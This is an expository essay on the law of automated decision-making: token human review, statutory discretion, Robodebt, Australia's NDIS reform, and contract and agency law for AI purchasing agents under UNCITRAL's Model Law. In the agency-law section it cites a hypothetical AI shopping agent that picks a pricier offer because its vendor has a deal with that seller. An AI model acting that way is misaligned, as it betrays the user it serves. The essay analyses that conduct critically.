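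A token human reviewer can leave an applicant worse off than open automation would. A company that relies on the contract exception must disclose that software made the decision, explain the logic and provide human intervention on request. If the company has a token reviewer, it may instead tell the applicant that an employee has already considered the case. The applicant then loses the special right to human intervention, even though no person really made the decision.

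Courts can judge whether a decision was automated by looking at what human reviewers did. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a case about drivers whom Uber had removed for suspected fraud. Uber argued that employees had been involved, but the court found their intervention was not much more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. The SCHUFA judgment is similar, since the score counted as the decision even though a bank had a formal role.

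This closes the loophole in principle, but enforcement depends on someone discovering that the review was only a formality. Rejected applicants cannot see how long an employee spent on their files. The French drivers complained about Uber in 2020, but the company was not fined for automated decisions until 2026, even though the AP described a process with no human intervention. It would have been harder to prove that a reviewer existed but never considered the cases.

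Changing what triggers the rules would weaken the incentive to add nominal reviewers. Adding one does not take a system outside Colorado's law if the technology still materially influences the decision, and it does not change a system's purpose under the AI Act. The disadvantage is that such rules cover many more systems, so some users who already exercise careful judgement must do the paperwork too. The extra coverage seems worthwhile for dismissals and loans, where the person affected has much to lose. An organisation may still appoint token overseers to comply and then give them no time to do the work. Experiments can test whether even conscientious reviewers catch the software's mistakes.

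A lender that cannot afford four reviewers might do better to automate openly, if an exception allows it, and spend its money on appeals. If it refuses 60 people a day and one in ten asks for a person, the six half-hour appeals would take three hours. That costs less than a full-time token reviewer, and everyone who appeals gets a proper hearing. But people have to know they can ask. In a Dutch survey that the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention, according to PPC Land. The refusal letter should therefore name the person to contact and explain what new information could change the result.

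## Official powers that leave a choice

A benefits office can pay or refuse a claim only under a power that a statute gives it, often through a named office-holder, whereas a private lender can refuse a loan for almost any reason the law does not forbid. If the office uses software to exercise that power in a way the statute does not allow, the decision can be unlawful even if a person would have given the same answer.

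Suppose a statute creates an emergency rent benefit. People must claim it within 28 days of losing their job. The office must reject late claims, but it may accept one if refusal would cause severe hardship. A woman claims on day 40 because she has spent five weeks in hospital.

### Rules, judgment and discretion

Whether her claim is late is a bound decision, because the statute fixes the answer once the office knows the dates. Whether refusal would cause "severe hardship" takes judgment, because someone has to interpret the phrase and apply it to her circumstances. The word "may" then gives the office discretion to accept or refuse the claim even if it finds hardship, as long as it acts for the purposes of the statute.

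Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, draw a similar contrast between two imaginary benefits. One goes to everyone listed in a database as an Australian citizen, and the other goes to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty. Software can check the database at least as accurately as a clerk, but deciding whether someone is at risk of poverty requires an assessment of their life. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for Australian agencies that want new legislation, gives other examples of such judgments, including whether someone has made reasonable efforts and whether a course of action is in the public interest.

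Discretion does not always mean that the options are tied. The office may be free to refuse the woman in hospital even though accepting her claim is plainly better. Contracts can also give one side discretion, but private law governs how a company uses it.

### Duties that automation can breach

The person the statute authorises must make the decision or lawfully delegate it. If a benefits office simply installs a vendor's software and lets it decide claims, a court may find that no authorised person made those decisions.

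Officials must also consider the individual case. If someone files a claim late because they were in hospital, and the form has no field for this, the software will reject the claim without anyone having considered the reason for the delay.

An official who has discretion may adopt a policy for using it but must stay open to exceptions. Lawyers call a breach of this duty "fettering" the discretion. An office could normally accept late claims from people with less than $500 in savings, but it could not refuse to hear from anyone who has $600. Code applies a cutoff like this to everyone unless its designers provide for exceptions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells agencies that Senate committees will check whether an automated system might apply fixed criteria inflexibly to decisions that need individual consideration.

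An official can take part in an automated decision without exercising any discretion. Brennan and colleagues cite the New South Wales Ombudsman's view that a system's outputs are unlawful if officials cannot exercise a genuine discretion that a statute gave them, or in practice do not. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool classifies how much support older people receive. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, assessors collected the data but could not override the result, and the department received 834 requests for internal review. Whether this is unlawful depends on the statute. If the law itself makes the tool's answer final, the assessor has no discretion to exercise, and anyone who objects would need Parliament to change the law.

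### Germany's test for full automation

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), as reproduced by Lexmea, allows automatic equipment to issue an administrative act entirely by itself if a legal provision permits this and there is neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). A margin of assessment exists when the law gives the authority the final decision on how an open term applies, so that courts review that decision only in part.

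Germany has separate procedural codes for tax and social benefits, but the rent benefit is still a useful test of the wording. If a legal provision allowed it, software could reject a late claim that raised no question of hardship. It could not accept a late claim under the hardship exception, because the word "may" leaves room for discretion.

If the legislature changed "may" to "must", the authority would lose its discretion, but "severe hardship" would be as vague as before. German courts usually review the application of such terms in full. When they do, the authority has no margin of assessment, and section 35a would not rule out automation. The section therefore protects the authority's freedom to choose more than it protects claimants from crude judgments about hardship.

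It also covers only acts issued entirely by machine, so officials can still use software to prepare their decisions. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's *Germany* (2026) describes the hope that technology will free civil servants for atypical cases and for tasks that need judgment and empathy. That works only if the system can identify the atypical cases.

### Whether a computer-generated letter is a decision

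Section 35a presupposes that a machine can issue an official decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court judges adopted a test that makes this doubtful in Australia.

In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about $1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in late-payment interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The Commissioner of Taxation may do this if satisfied, for example, that special circumstances make it fair and reasonable, so deciding the request required both judgment and discretion.

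The officer handling the request discussed payment with Pintarich and then typed some details into a template. The resulting letter offered to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, which it described as a "payout figure" that included interest. The officer sent the letter without reading it. Pintarich relied on it, borrowed from a bank and paid on time. The office later demanded more than $340,000 in interest, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel only a small part.

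All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would clear the whole debt, but the majority found that nobody had decided to cancel the interest. In their view, a decision required someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and express it outwardly. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but expected such mix-ups to be rare.

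Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. He reasoned that an official who dictates a letter, gets back a wrong version and signs it unread has still made a decision, and that using a template should make no difference. He added that departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions, so the legal idea of a decision could not stay fixed. *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear an appeal.

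The majority's test protects public money, since the agency would otherwise have lost about $318,000 through a template letter without any authorised person considering it. But Pintarich had only the letter and could not know what the officer had been thinking. Kerr's approach puts the risk of an unread letter on the agency, which can prevent the mistake by reading letters before sending them.

The case does not settle what happens when an agency designs a system to decide alone, and the majority accepted that their test might not suit every issue. Applied literally, their test would mean that a fully automated system never makes a decision. Claimants might then have no decision to challenge if the system rejected them, and could not rely on the result if it accepted them. Parliament can avoid both problems by providing that a computer's action counts as the office-holder's own. Brennan and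 colleagues report that Australian federal statutes contained 46 provisions delegating decisions to computers by 2024.

### A calculation that was unlawful

When the law dictates a decision, there is no discretion for software to restrict, but the software can still apply the wrong rule. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, did this. Benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, but tax records gave only a yearly total. The scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the average as actual earnings.

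Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. A worker earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and correctly claims $600 in each of the other 13. The software averages their yearly income of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would be $200, so the software calculates an overpayment of $400 for each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit and issues a demand for $5,200 that the worker does not owe.

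The arithmetic is correct, but the statute does not call for that calculation. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) recounts that a Royal Commission found in July 2023 that the scheme was unlawful. Sending each notice to a reviewer would have done little good if the reviewer only repeated the calculation. Someone with legal authority needed to compare every input with the wording of the statute before the first notice went out.

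They also need to repeat the comparison whenever the law changes. In 2025, according to Brennan and colleagues, a Commonwealth Ombudsman report subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't" found that a government department had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' income support through another automated system.

### Australian reform in late 2026

Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (Attorney-General's Department, 2025) summarised a consultation that closed in January 2025, and the government has since given the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework. *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (Tin Tức, 2026) reported on 5 November 2026 that the government had set no date for a draft.

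Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions. The House of Representatives was still considering it in November.

Parliament has allowed more automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported the passage of the NDIS bill on 24 August. The bill lets the head of the agency that runs the scheme use computers for "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment and forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed the use of computers for discretionary decisions.

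The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains how the automated decisions should work. The agency head must first publish a procedure listing circumstances that a computer can identify objectively and the outcome that always follows from each. For example, the software might approve a claim for equipment if the item is cheap, appears on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan. A case outside the listed circumstances goes to a person. The computer's action counts as the agency head's own, which deals with the difficulty in *Pintarich*, and existing rights of review continue. The government later added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the department's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026).

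This guards against software that decides without set rules, but a case goes to a person only if it fails to match the list. The procedure can also list circumstances in which the answer is always no, and someone who matches one of them may have an unusual reason, missing from the list, to get a different answer. Brennan and colleagues, writing before the amendments, wanted a general ban on automating discretion, with a narrow exception for decisions that clearly benefit the person affected. That exception makes sense because a claimant loses nothing if software approves the claim without an official seeing it.

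### Not knowing what the law requires

The NDIS model assumes that someone can say in advance what the right answer is. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, questions this. Judges sometimes have what philosophers call normative uncertainty, meaning that they do not know what they ought to do, even when they know the facts. This differs from parity, where neither option is better. Cox's argument against automated adjudication runs roughly as follows:

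1. Supporters of automation say that people have a right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.
2. This assumes that designers know what "better" means, and often they do not.
3. Building a machine usually requires them to fix an objective anyway, so they pick one.
4. Picking one view and ignoring the others can be irrational, because it takes no account of what is at stake if the view is wrong.
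5. Therefore a machine with a fixed objective may be unable to aim at the better decision.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that "severe hardship" means losing one's home, and a 40% chance that it also includes going short of food. A claimant will keep her home but cannot buy enough to eat. The official regards wrongly refusing her as ten times as bad as wrongly paying her. If wrongly paying her counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm of paying is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and the expected harm of refusing is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the official should pay her. Software that applies the more likely definition would refuse every such claim.

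Cox adds that picking one view violates dominance, the principle that you should not choose an option that is worse on one view and better on none. For example, if the office refuses the claimant, it could also refer her to a food bank at no cost. The referral helps on the broader definition but makes no difference on the strict one, so software built only on the strict definition would not favor offering it.

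The argument has limits. The figure of ten is itself a value judgment, and many lawyers would say that an official must apply the most convincing reading of a statute rather than hedge between readings. A programmer could also give the software both definitions and a weight for each. Cox criticizes the fixed objective, and she accepts that machines may be able to help with normative judgments.

Cox also does not think that humans are preferable to machines because they can explain themselves. People want a decision letter to give the actual reasons for the decision. But the official in the example would probably write that the claimant's circumstances amount to severe hardship, despite thinking that they probably do not. Cox concludes that judges who respond rationally to uncertainty will not generally give the kind of explanation that critics demand of machines. A benefits official might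 give one by admitting that the law is unclear and that a wrongful refusal would do more harm than a wrongful award.

Cox does not claim to have a general answer to the remaining question of how many cases one choice should govern. A self-driving car needs a rule in advance, but courts may exist partly to confront hard cases one at a time.

### The case for fixed rules

When officials decide one case at a time, the outcome can depend on which official decides. Suppose two officials each receive the same 100 late claims, and one accepts 20 while the other accepts 60. At least 40 claimants would get different answers from the two officials. Cox cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that algorithms can remove such "unwanted variability in judgments". She also cites Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, who sees rules written into software as a commitment to generality that guards against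 arbitrary treatment.

This is a strong argument, particularly for claimants who cannot afford an appeal. But software can base its decisions only on the facts it records. If it records savings and rent but not illness, it gives the woman in hospital the same answer as someone who forgot the deadline. It will also give her that answer every time she applies, whereas a second official might notice what the first one missed.

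Suppose the rent benefit office receives 1,000 late claims a year, and a careful review would find severe hardship in 400. A rule that accepts anyone with less than $500 in savings and rent due within 14 days would accept 320 of the 400, along with 20 people who are not in hardship. If the rule also decided refusals, it would refuse the other 80 people in hardship.

The office could instead use the rule to accept those 340 claims and send the other 660 to officials. At 20 minutes each, these would take 220 hours a year, compared with 333 hours for reviewing all 1,000. If the officials found 60 of the 80 missed claimants and wrongly accepted 30 other people, total errors would fall from 100 to 70. If they wrongly accepted 100 people instead of 30, total errors would rise to 140, though the number of people wrongly refused would still fall from 80 to 20. The legislature or a senior official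 should decide openly which kind of error matters more.

The statute would have to permit the automatic acceptances. Under section 35a's test, the legislature would first have to make that part of the exception a rule that leaves no choice, by replacing "may" with "must" and writing the $500 and 14-day limits into the statute. Under a law like the NDIS bill, the head of the office could instead list the same limits in a published procedure.

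The officials who handle the remaining claims should have shared guidance on what "severe hardship" means and be able to see how colleagues decided similar cases. This would make their decisions more consistent without restricting their discretion, as long as they can depart from the guidance and record why. The official who opens the claim from day 40 can then read the hospital's letter, ask how long the woman's savings will last, and accept the claim even if she has $900 in the bank.

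## Commitments and duties under contract

A company can let software make contracts without the statutory authority that a benefits office needs before it lets software decide claims. The company's suppliers often can't tell whether a person or a program sent an order. If a manufacturer's purchasing software orders valves that no employee approved, the manufacturer may have to pay for them.

English and American courts decide whether a contract exists mostly by asking what a reasonable person in the other side's position would have understood. A supplier who receives an ordinary order for valves from a manufacturer's usual account would understand that the manufacturer wants to buy them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every American state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing.

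### How an agent binds a company

When an employee signs a contract, the law of agency determines whether the signature binds the company, which lawyers call the principal. The signature can bind the company through actual authority, apparent authority or ratification.

Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do and whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who may spend up to $100 to send a document that must arrive by 10 a.m. The agent can probably choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service, because the principal left the choice of carrier open and the postal service had been having problems. Spending $150 would exceed the agent's authority, and the agent would owe the principal the extra $50.

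Apparent authority protects outsiders when the principal's own words or conduct lead them to reasonably believe that the agent may act. Suppose the manufacturer pays for forty orders that its software placed, several of them above $12,000. It then cuts the software's limit to $10,000 without telling its suppliers. If the next order is for $14,000, the supplier can argue that the manufacturer's past payments gave it reason to believe such orders were authorized.

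Ratification happens when a principal who knows the important facts later accepts an act that the agent had no authority to perform. The principal must accept the whole transaction, so the manufacturer can't keep the valves and reject the price. A manager who learns of an unauthorised order and then puts the valves into production has probably ratified it, but a warehouse worker who unpacks them, unaware of any problem, probably has not.

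### Why software fits agency law imperfectly

A legal agent is a person who agrees to act for a principal and under the principal's control. Software cannot agree to anything, and it has no money, so nobody can recover a loss from it. When a human agent exceeds their authority, the supplier may have a claim against the agent. With software, the loss falls on the manufacturer, the supplier or possibly the software's vendor.

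Human agents also owe loyalty to their principal, the person they act for. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds one offer at $425 and another at $450, and takes the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The shopper might have a complaint against the vendor, but would first have to discover that the cheaper offer existed.

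A court can avoid these difficulties by treating the program as a tool, like a fax machine. The order is then the manufacturer's own act, and the court need not decide what authority the software had. But the manufacturer can then no longer argue that the supplier knew the order exceeded that authority. If a supplier knows that a clerk may not spend more than $10,000, the clerk's $14,000 order does not bind the manufacturer. If a program treated as a tool places the same order, the manufacturer has to argue that the supplier knew it was a mistake, which may be harder to prove.

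Login credentials do not establish an agent's legal authority either. An IT administrator who gives the purchasing agent a password may have no power to authorize it to sign contracts. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current technical protocols can show that a system let an agent in, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose a registry that ties every agent to a legal person and to machine-readable limits on what it may do. They are promoting their own design and list its empirical validation as an open question, but the problem they describe is real.

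### The UNCITRAL Model Law

In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts common rules for international trade, completed its Model Law on Automated Contracting. A model law is a template that has no force until a state enacts it. Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it.

Article 7 settles whose act it was, in this order:

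1. If the parties have agreed a procedure for attributing the system's actions, that procedure applies.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. An unexpected outcome is not, by itself, a reason to deny attribution.
4. Other law determines the consequences, such as who must pay damages.

According to the guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law, the user is the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Suppose the manufacturer rents its purchasing agent from a vendor, which runs the software on its own servers. The manufacturer chose to deploy the agent, set its goals and receives the valves, so the order counts as the manufacturer's even if the manufacturer does not know about each step the software takes. Article 7 also leaves agency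 law in place, according to the guide, so a purchasing firm that uses the software for a client can still bind the client.

Under Article 8, which is optional, the other party may not rely on an automated action if the party to whom the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that it was unexpected. The action is still attributed to the same party.

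Suppose the manufacturer has ordered 100 valves at $90 each every month for two years. If a fault leads its agent to order 10,000, a supplier who fills the $900,000 order without checking with the manufacturer will have difficulty enforcing it under Article 8. If the agent orders 140, the supplier has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the manufacturer must pay $12,600. Article 8 therefore protects companies much better from obvious mistakes than from ordinary ones, although ordinary ones may cost more in total.

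No state appears to have enacted the Model Law yet, and the overview of enactments issued on 1 September (UNCITRAL, 2026) has no column for it. In a May note, UNCITRAL (2026) described the uptake of its electronic commerce texts as uneven. A model law published by the Commonwealth Secretariat in 2025 may help, since it aims to make the newer UNCITRAL texts easier for Commonwealth states to adopt, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. For now, UNCITRAL's Model Law is mainly useful to companies as a guide to what to write into their own contracts.

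### Draft clauses for unexpected outcomes

The European Law Institute (ELI) is working with UNCITRAL on model terms for automated contracting between businesses. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a draft from May 2026, still awaits the institute's approval. Under the draft, each party would normally bear the legal effects of what its own system does, and the parties could choose among three definitions of an "unexpected outcome".

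The choice matters when, for example, a contract allows automated orders of up to 500 valves, the manufacturer has set its own agent's limit at 200, and the agent orders 400 for a month when the factory will be closed.

| An outcome is unexpected if it ... | Is the order for 400 unexpected? |
|---|---|
| falls outside the limits or purposes in the contract | No, because the contract allows 500 |
| is one the parties could not reasonably have expected | Perhaps, if the supplier knew about the closure |
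| departs from the settings that the user chose in line with the contract | Yes, because the manufacturer chose 200 |

The last definition is convenient for the manufacturer but hard on the supplier, who cannot see the setting. A supplier who accepts it should ask for the number in writing.

The draft also offers four ways to deal with an unexpected outcome. The simplest is that the outcome does not bind the party whose system produced it. Another lets that party object promptly, after which both sides review the action and may agree to release it. A third requires prompt notice but lets the party choose to keep the deal. This gives the manufacturer a small risk-free advantage, because it can accept the mistaken order if valve prices rise the next day and reject it if they fall. The fourth makes the order binding unless the manufacturer gives prompt notice.

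A party can meet a notice requirement only if someone spots the event it has to report. A manufacturer that signs the fourth version therefore needs an employee to look at unusual orders within hours or days, even if nobody has to approve them beforehand.

### When both sides are programs

*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal, is the leading case on mistakes in contracts made between trading programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it automatically. In April 2017, when one ether sold for about 0.04 bitcoin, Quoine changed some passwords without updating every system that needed them, so its own trading program stopped receiving outside prices and placing new orders.

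With few orders left on the exchange, B2C2's program fell back on 10 bitcoin for one ether, a price its programmer had chosen for times when data ran short. Meanwhile, Quoine's software calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed money no longer had enough collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, compared with the 12 bitcoin or so it would have received at the normal price.

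Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Under Quoine's terms, completed orders were irreversible. A separate document on its website allowed it to cancel trades at abnormal prices, but the courts held that the document was never part of the contract.

Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake. In Singapore, one side's mistake about a term can make a contract void at common law if the other side actually knew of it. A court can also set the contract aside in equity if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Because the trades were made by programs, which have no knowledge of their own, the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

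B2C2 won its contract claim by four votes to one. The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept such an offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They found that he was not, and that he had chosen the price to protect B2C2 when its program lacked reliable data. The majority also thought the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contracts.

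Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. This test is closer to Article 8, which depends on what the other party ought to have known. Article 8 might have helped the buyers, but it applies only where the parties have not agreed otherwise, and B2C2 could have pointed to the clause that made completed trades irreversible.

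The majority's test, which depends on what the programmer foresaw, suits a program whose author typed in the number 10. It is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, since nobody may have chosen the price it offers. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would infer a company's state of mind from how it designed and operated its system, but left the matter to judges. The majority's test can also favour a company that never thinks about extreme cases, because a court will find less knowledge to hold against it. Someone with commercial authority should set an agent's fallback prices and record the reasons for them, as B2C2 won partly because its programmer could explain the fallback price he had chosen.

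### A chatbot's wrong answer

An automated statement can cost a company money without forming or changing a contract. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

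British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, over statements by its chatbot. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

The tribunal decided the Air Canada case on negligent misrepresentation, although people sometimes cite it as proof that a chatbot can bind a company to a contract. It found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that the customer had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. It did not find that the chatbot's answer was an agreement to a cheaper fare. The decision does not bind other courts, but it is a warning about the purchasing agent's messages.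 If the agent tells a supplier that a large order is certain, and the supplier buys steel because of that, the manufacturer may face a claim even though the agent never placed the order.

### When the user agrees and the website objects

However much authority a company gives its agent, it cannot consent on behalf of the businesses the agent deals with. *Amazon v Perplexity* concerns an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that logs into people's Amazon accounts and shops for them. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

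Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian statute. On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge considered Amazon's refusal decisive even where customers had given the assistant permission. This was consistent with a 2016 ruling against a company called Power Ventures, which Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises as allowing a platform to shut out a third party even though users had willingly shared their passwords with it.

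The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the injunction on 4 August. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The users had therefore accessed Amazon's computers themselves, and Perplexity probably had not broken the statute. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. On 10 September, the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling sent the lawsuit back to the district court, so the case has not ended.

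The court ruled only on access under these statutes and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as in tort. It also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling that protected Perplexity therefore leaves the user more exposed. If a supplier's website forbids automated ordering and the purchasing agent logs in anyway, the manufacturer is the one that accessed the site, and it may have broken a contract with the supplier. A manager should decide whether to accept that risk or ask the supplier for permission.

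### Acting under an existing contract

Forming a contract normally takes two parties, so a supplier who notices an odd order can question it. Once a contract exists, one party can often change both sides' rights and duties alone, by sending a notice or doing nothing. The Model Law covers these acts too, including modification and termination.

A contract can renew without anyone acting. Suppose the manufacturer pays $4,000 a month for valve maintenance, and the contract renews for three years unless the manufacturer gives notice 90 days before it ends. If the agent does nothing, the manufacturer owes another $144,000. An approval rule that applies only when the agent acts won't prevent this, so the agent needs an instruction to alert someone well before the notice deadline.

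A company can give up a right almost as easily. Suppose a supplier owes the manufacturer $500 for each day of delay and delivers 12 days late. The supplier apologises, and the manufacturer's agent, instructed to maintain good relations, replies that the delay is no problem. The supplier may argue that this message waived the $6,000. In English law, a party that knows of a serious breach and carries on with the contract can also lose the right to terminate for it. Existing law also does not clearly answer whether the manufacturer "knows" what only its software has read.

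Notices differ in their legal effect. A message confirming a delivery date changes little, while a report that valves are defective protects the manufacturer that bought them. Under the UN convention on international sales, a buyer who does not report a defect within a reasonable time loses the right to rely on it. A formal notice of breach may start a period in which the supplier must fix the problem or lose the contract.

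Termination carries the most risk, because if the manufacturer has no right to end the contract, its notice may itself be a serious breach. Suppose the agent misreads a clause and cancels an agreement with 18 months left, under which the supplier would have made $6,000 profit a month. The supplier could claim up to $108,000, less whatever it could reasonably earn by selling the valves elsewhere.

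Language models are good at predicting terms that a contract leaves out. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid negotiated terms in real contracts and asked experienced lawyers and language models to predict them from the remaining text. The lawyers were right 59% of the time and the models 88%, but the models' accuracy fell to about 60% when the parties had chosen something commercially unusual. An agent may therefore be wrong most often where a company negotiated unusual terms. Predicting a missing term is also different from deciding whether to use a right that the contract clearly gives.

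### Using a contractual discretion rationally

Some contracts leave a matter to one party's opinion. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered how that party must form that opinion. Renford Braganza, the chief engineer on a BP tanker, disappeared from the ship in the North Atlantic in 2009. His contract provided a death benefit of about $230,000, but not if "in the opinion of the Company" his own wilful act had caused his death. The internal inquiry team thought suicide was the most likely explanation. A BP manager accepted their view and refused to pay his widow.

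She won by three votes to two. The court borrowed its test from the review of public officials' decisions. The company must act in good faith and for the purpose of the contract, take relevant matters into account, ignore irrelevant ones, and not reach a result that no reasonable decision-maker could reach. The majority thought that a conclusion as improbable and serious as suicide needed strong evidence, and that the manager had relied on the inquiry's report without asking whether the evidence was strong enough. The dissenting judges thought BP had acted reasonably.

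The test does not apply to every contractual power. In *TAQA Bratani v RockRose* (2020), the High Court refused to apply it to an unqualified right to remove the operator of several oil fields. If a contract lets the manufacturer leave on 30 days' notice for any reason, the manufacturer's reasons generally don't matter in law, though the decision may still affect the business a great deal.

Suppose instead that the valve contract pays the supplier a yearly bonus unless, in the manufacturer's opinion, its deliveries were unsatisfactory. The agent finds that 9 of 60 deliveries (15%) were late and refuses the bonus because its threshold is 10%. But five of the nine were late because the manufacturer had changed the dates, and the other four are under 7% of deliveries. If the agent has no record of who caused each delay, it has failed to consider a relevant matter, and a court could set its refusal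 aside.

There is a reasonable case that software could satisfy the *Braganza* test. A court examines how the company reached its decision, and a program can check every delivery, apply the same standard each year and record what it considered. A human decision-maker can also fail the test, as the BP manager did. However, the clause calls for the company's *opinion*, and a court might hold that a person must hold that opinion. UNCITRAL's guide acknowledges that duties of reasonableness and good faith may involve examining a party's state of mind, but it contains no rule for automated systems.

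Whether a person should exercise a contractual discretion probably depends on how open it is. A company can decide in advance that late deliveries count only when the supplier caused them, and software can apply that rule if it has the right records. The software should pass the case to a person when the supplier raises something new, such as a flood. If the clause requires a judgement about someone's motives or honesty, as in *Braganza*, an accountable person should decide, because any list of relevant matters written beforehand will almost certainly be incomplete. If the parties would rather leave the decision to software, they can remove the discretion by rewriting the clause so that, for example, a bonus depends on a number.

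### Which acts need approval

The purchasing agent's possible acts can be sorted by how they affect the manufacturer's rights and duties, and by whether a person has already accepted that effect.

| The agent wants to ... | What changes | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Request a quote, marked as non-binding | Nothing | The agent |
| Order at agreed prices under a contract that a manager signed | A duty to pay on terms already accepted | The agent, within set quantities |
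| Accept a new supplier's terms | New duties, perhaps including exclusivity | A person |
| Change a price or specification | The existing bargain | A person, outside a range set beforehand |
| Let a contract renew | Duties for another term | A person, before the notice deadline |
| Report a defect | The manufacturer keeps its rights | The agent, which also informs a person |
| Excuse a late delivery | The manufacturer may lose a payment or a right to terminate | A person |
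| Refuse a bonus that depends on the company's opinion | The supplier's income | A person, unless a rule covers every relevant matter |
| Terminate for breach | The contract ends, with a possible claim for damages | A person, with legal advice |
| Use a site that forbids automated access | A possible breach of the site's terms | A person |

An agent should usually act without waiting when the act preserves a right. The manufacturer can withdraw a mistaken defect report with an apology, but it may lose the right if the agent waits a month for a manager to return from leave.

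The person who approves must also have the authority to bind the company, so the agent may have to send an exclusivity clause to someone more senior than the purchasing manager.

### Whether spending limits and agreed procedures are enough

For repeat orders under a signed contract, a company can probably rely on a cap on what the agent spends and an agreement with its suppliers on how automated orders work, without involving a person in each transaction. Caps are inexpensive and quick to set up. Article 7 gives priority to the procedure the parties have agreed, and a properly agreed clause on aberrant prices might have saved Quoine from the lawsuit.

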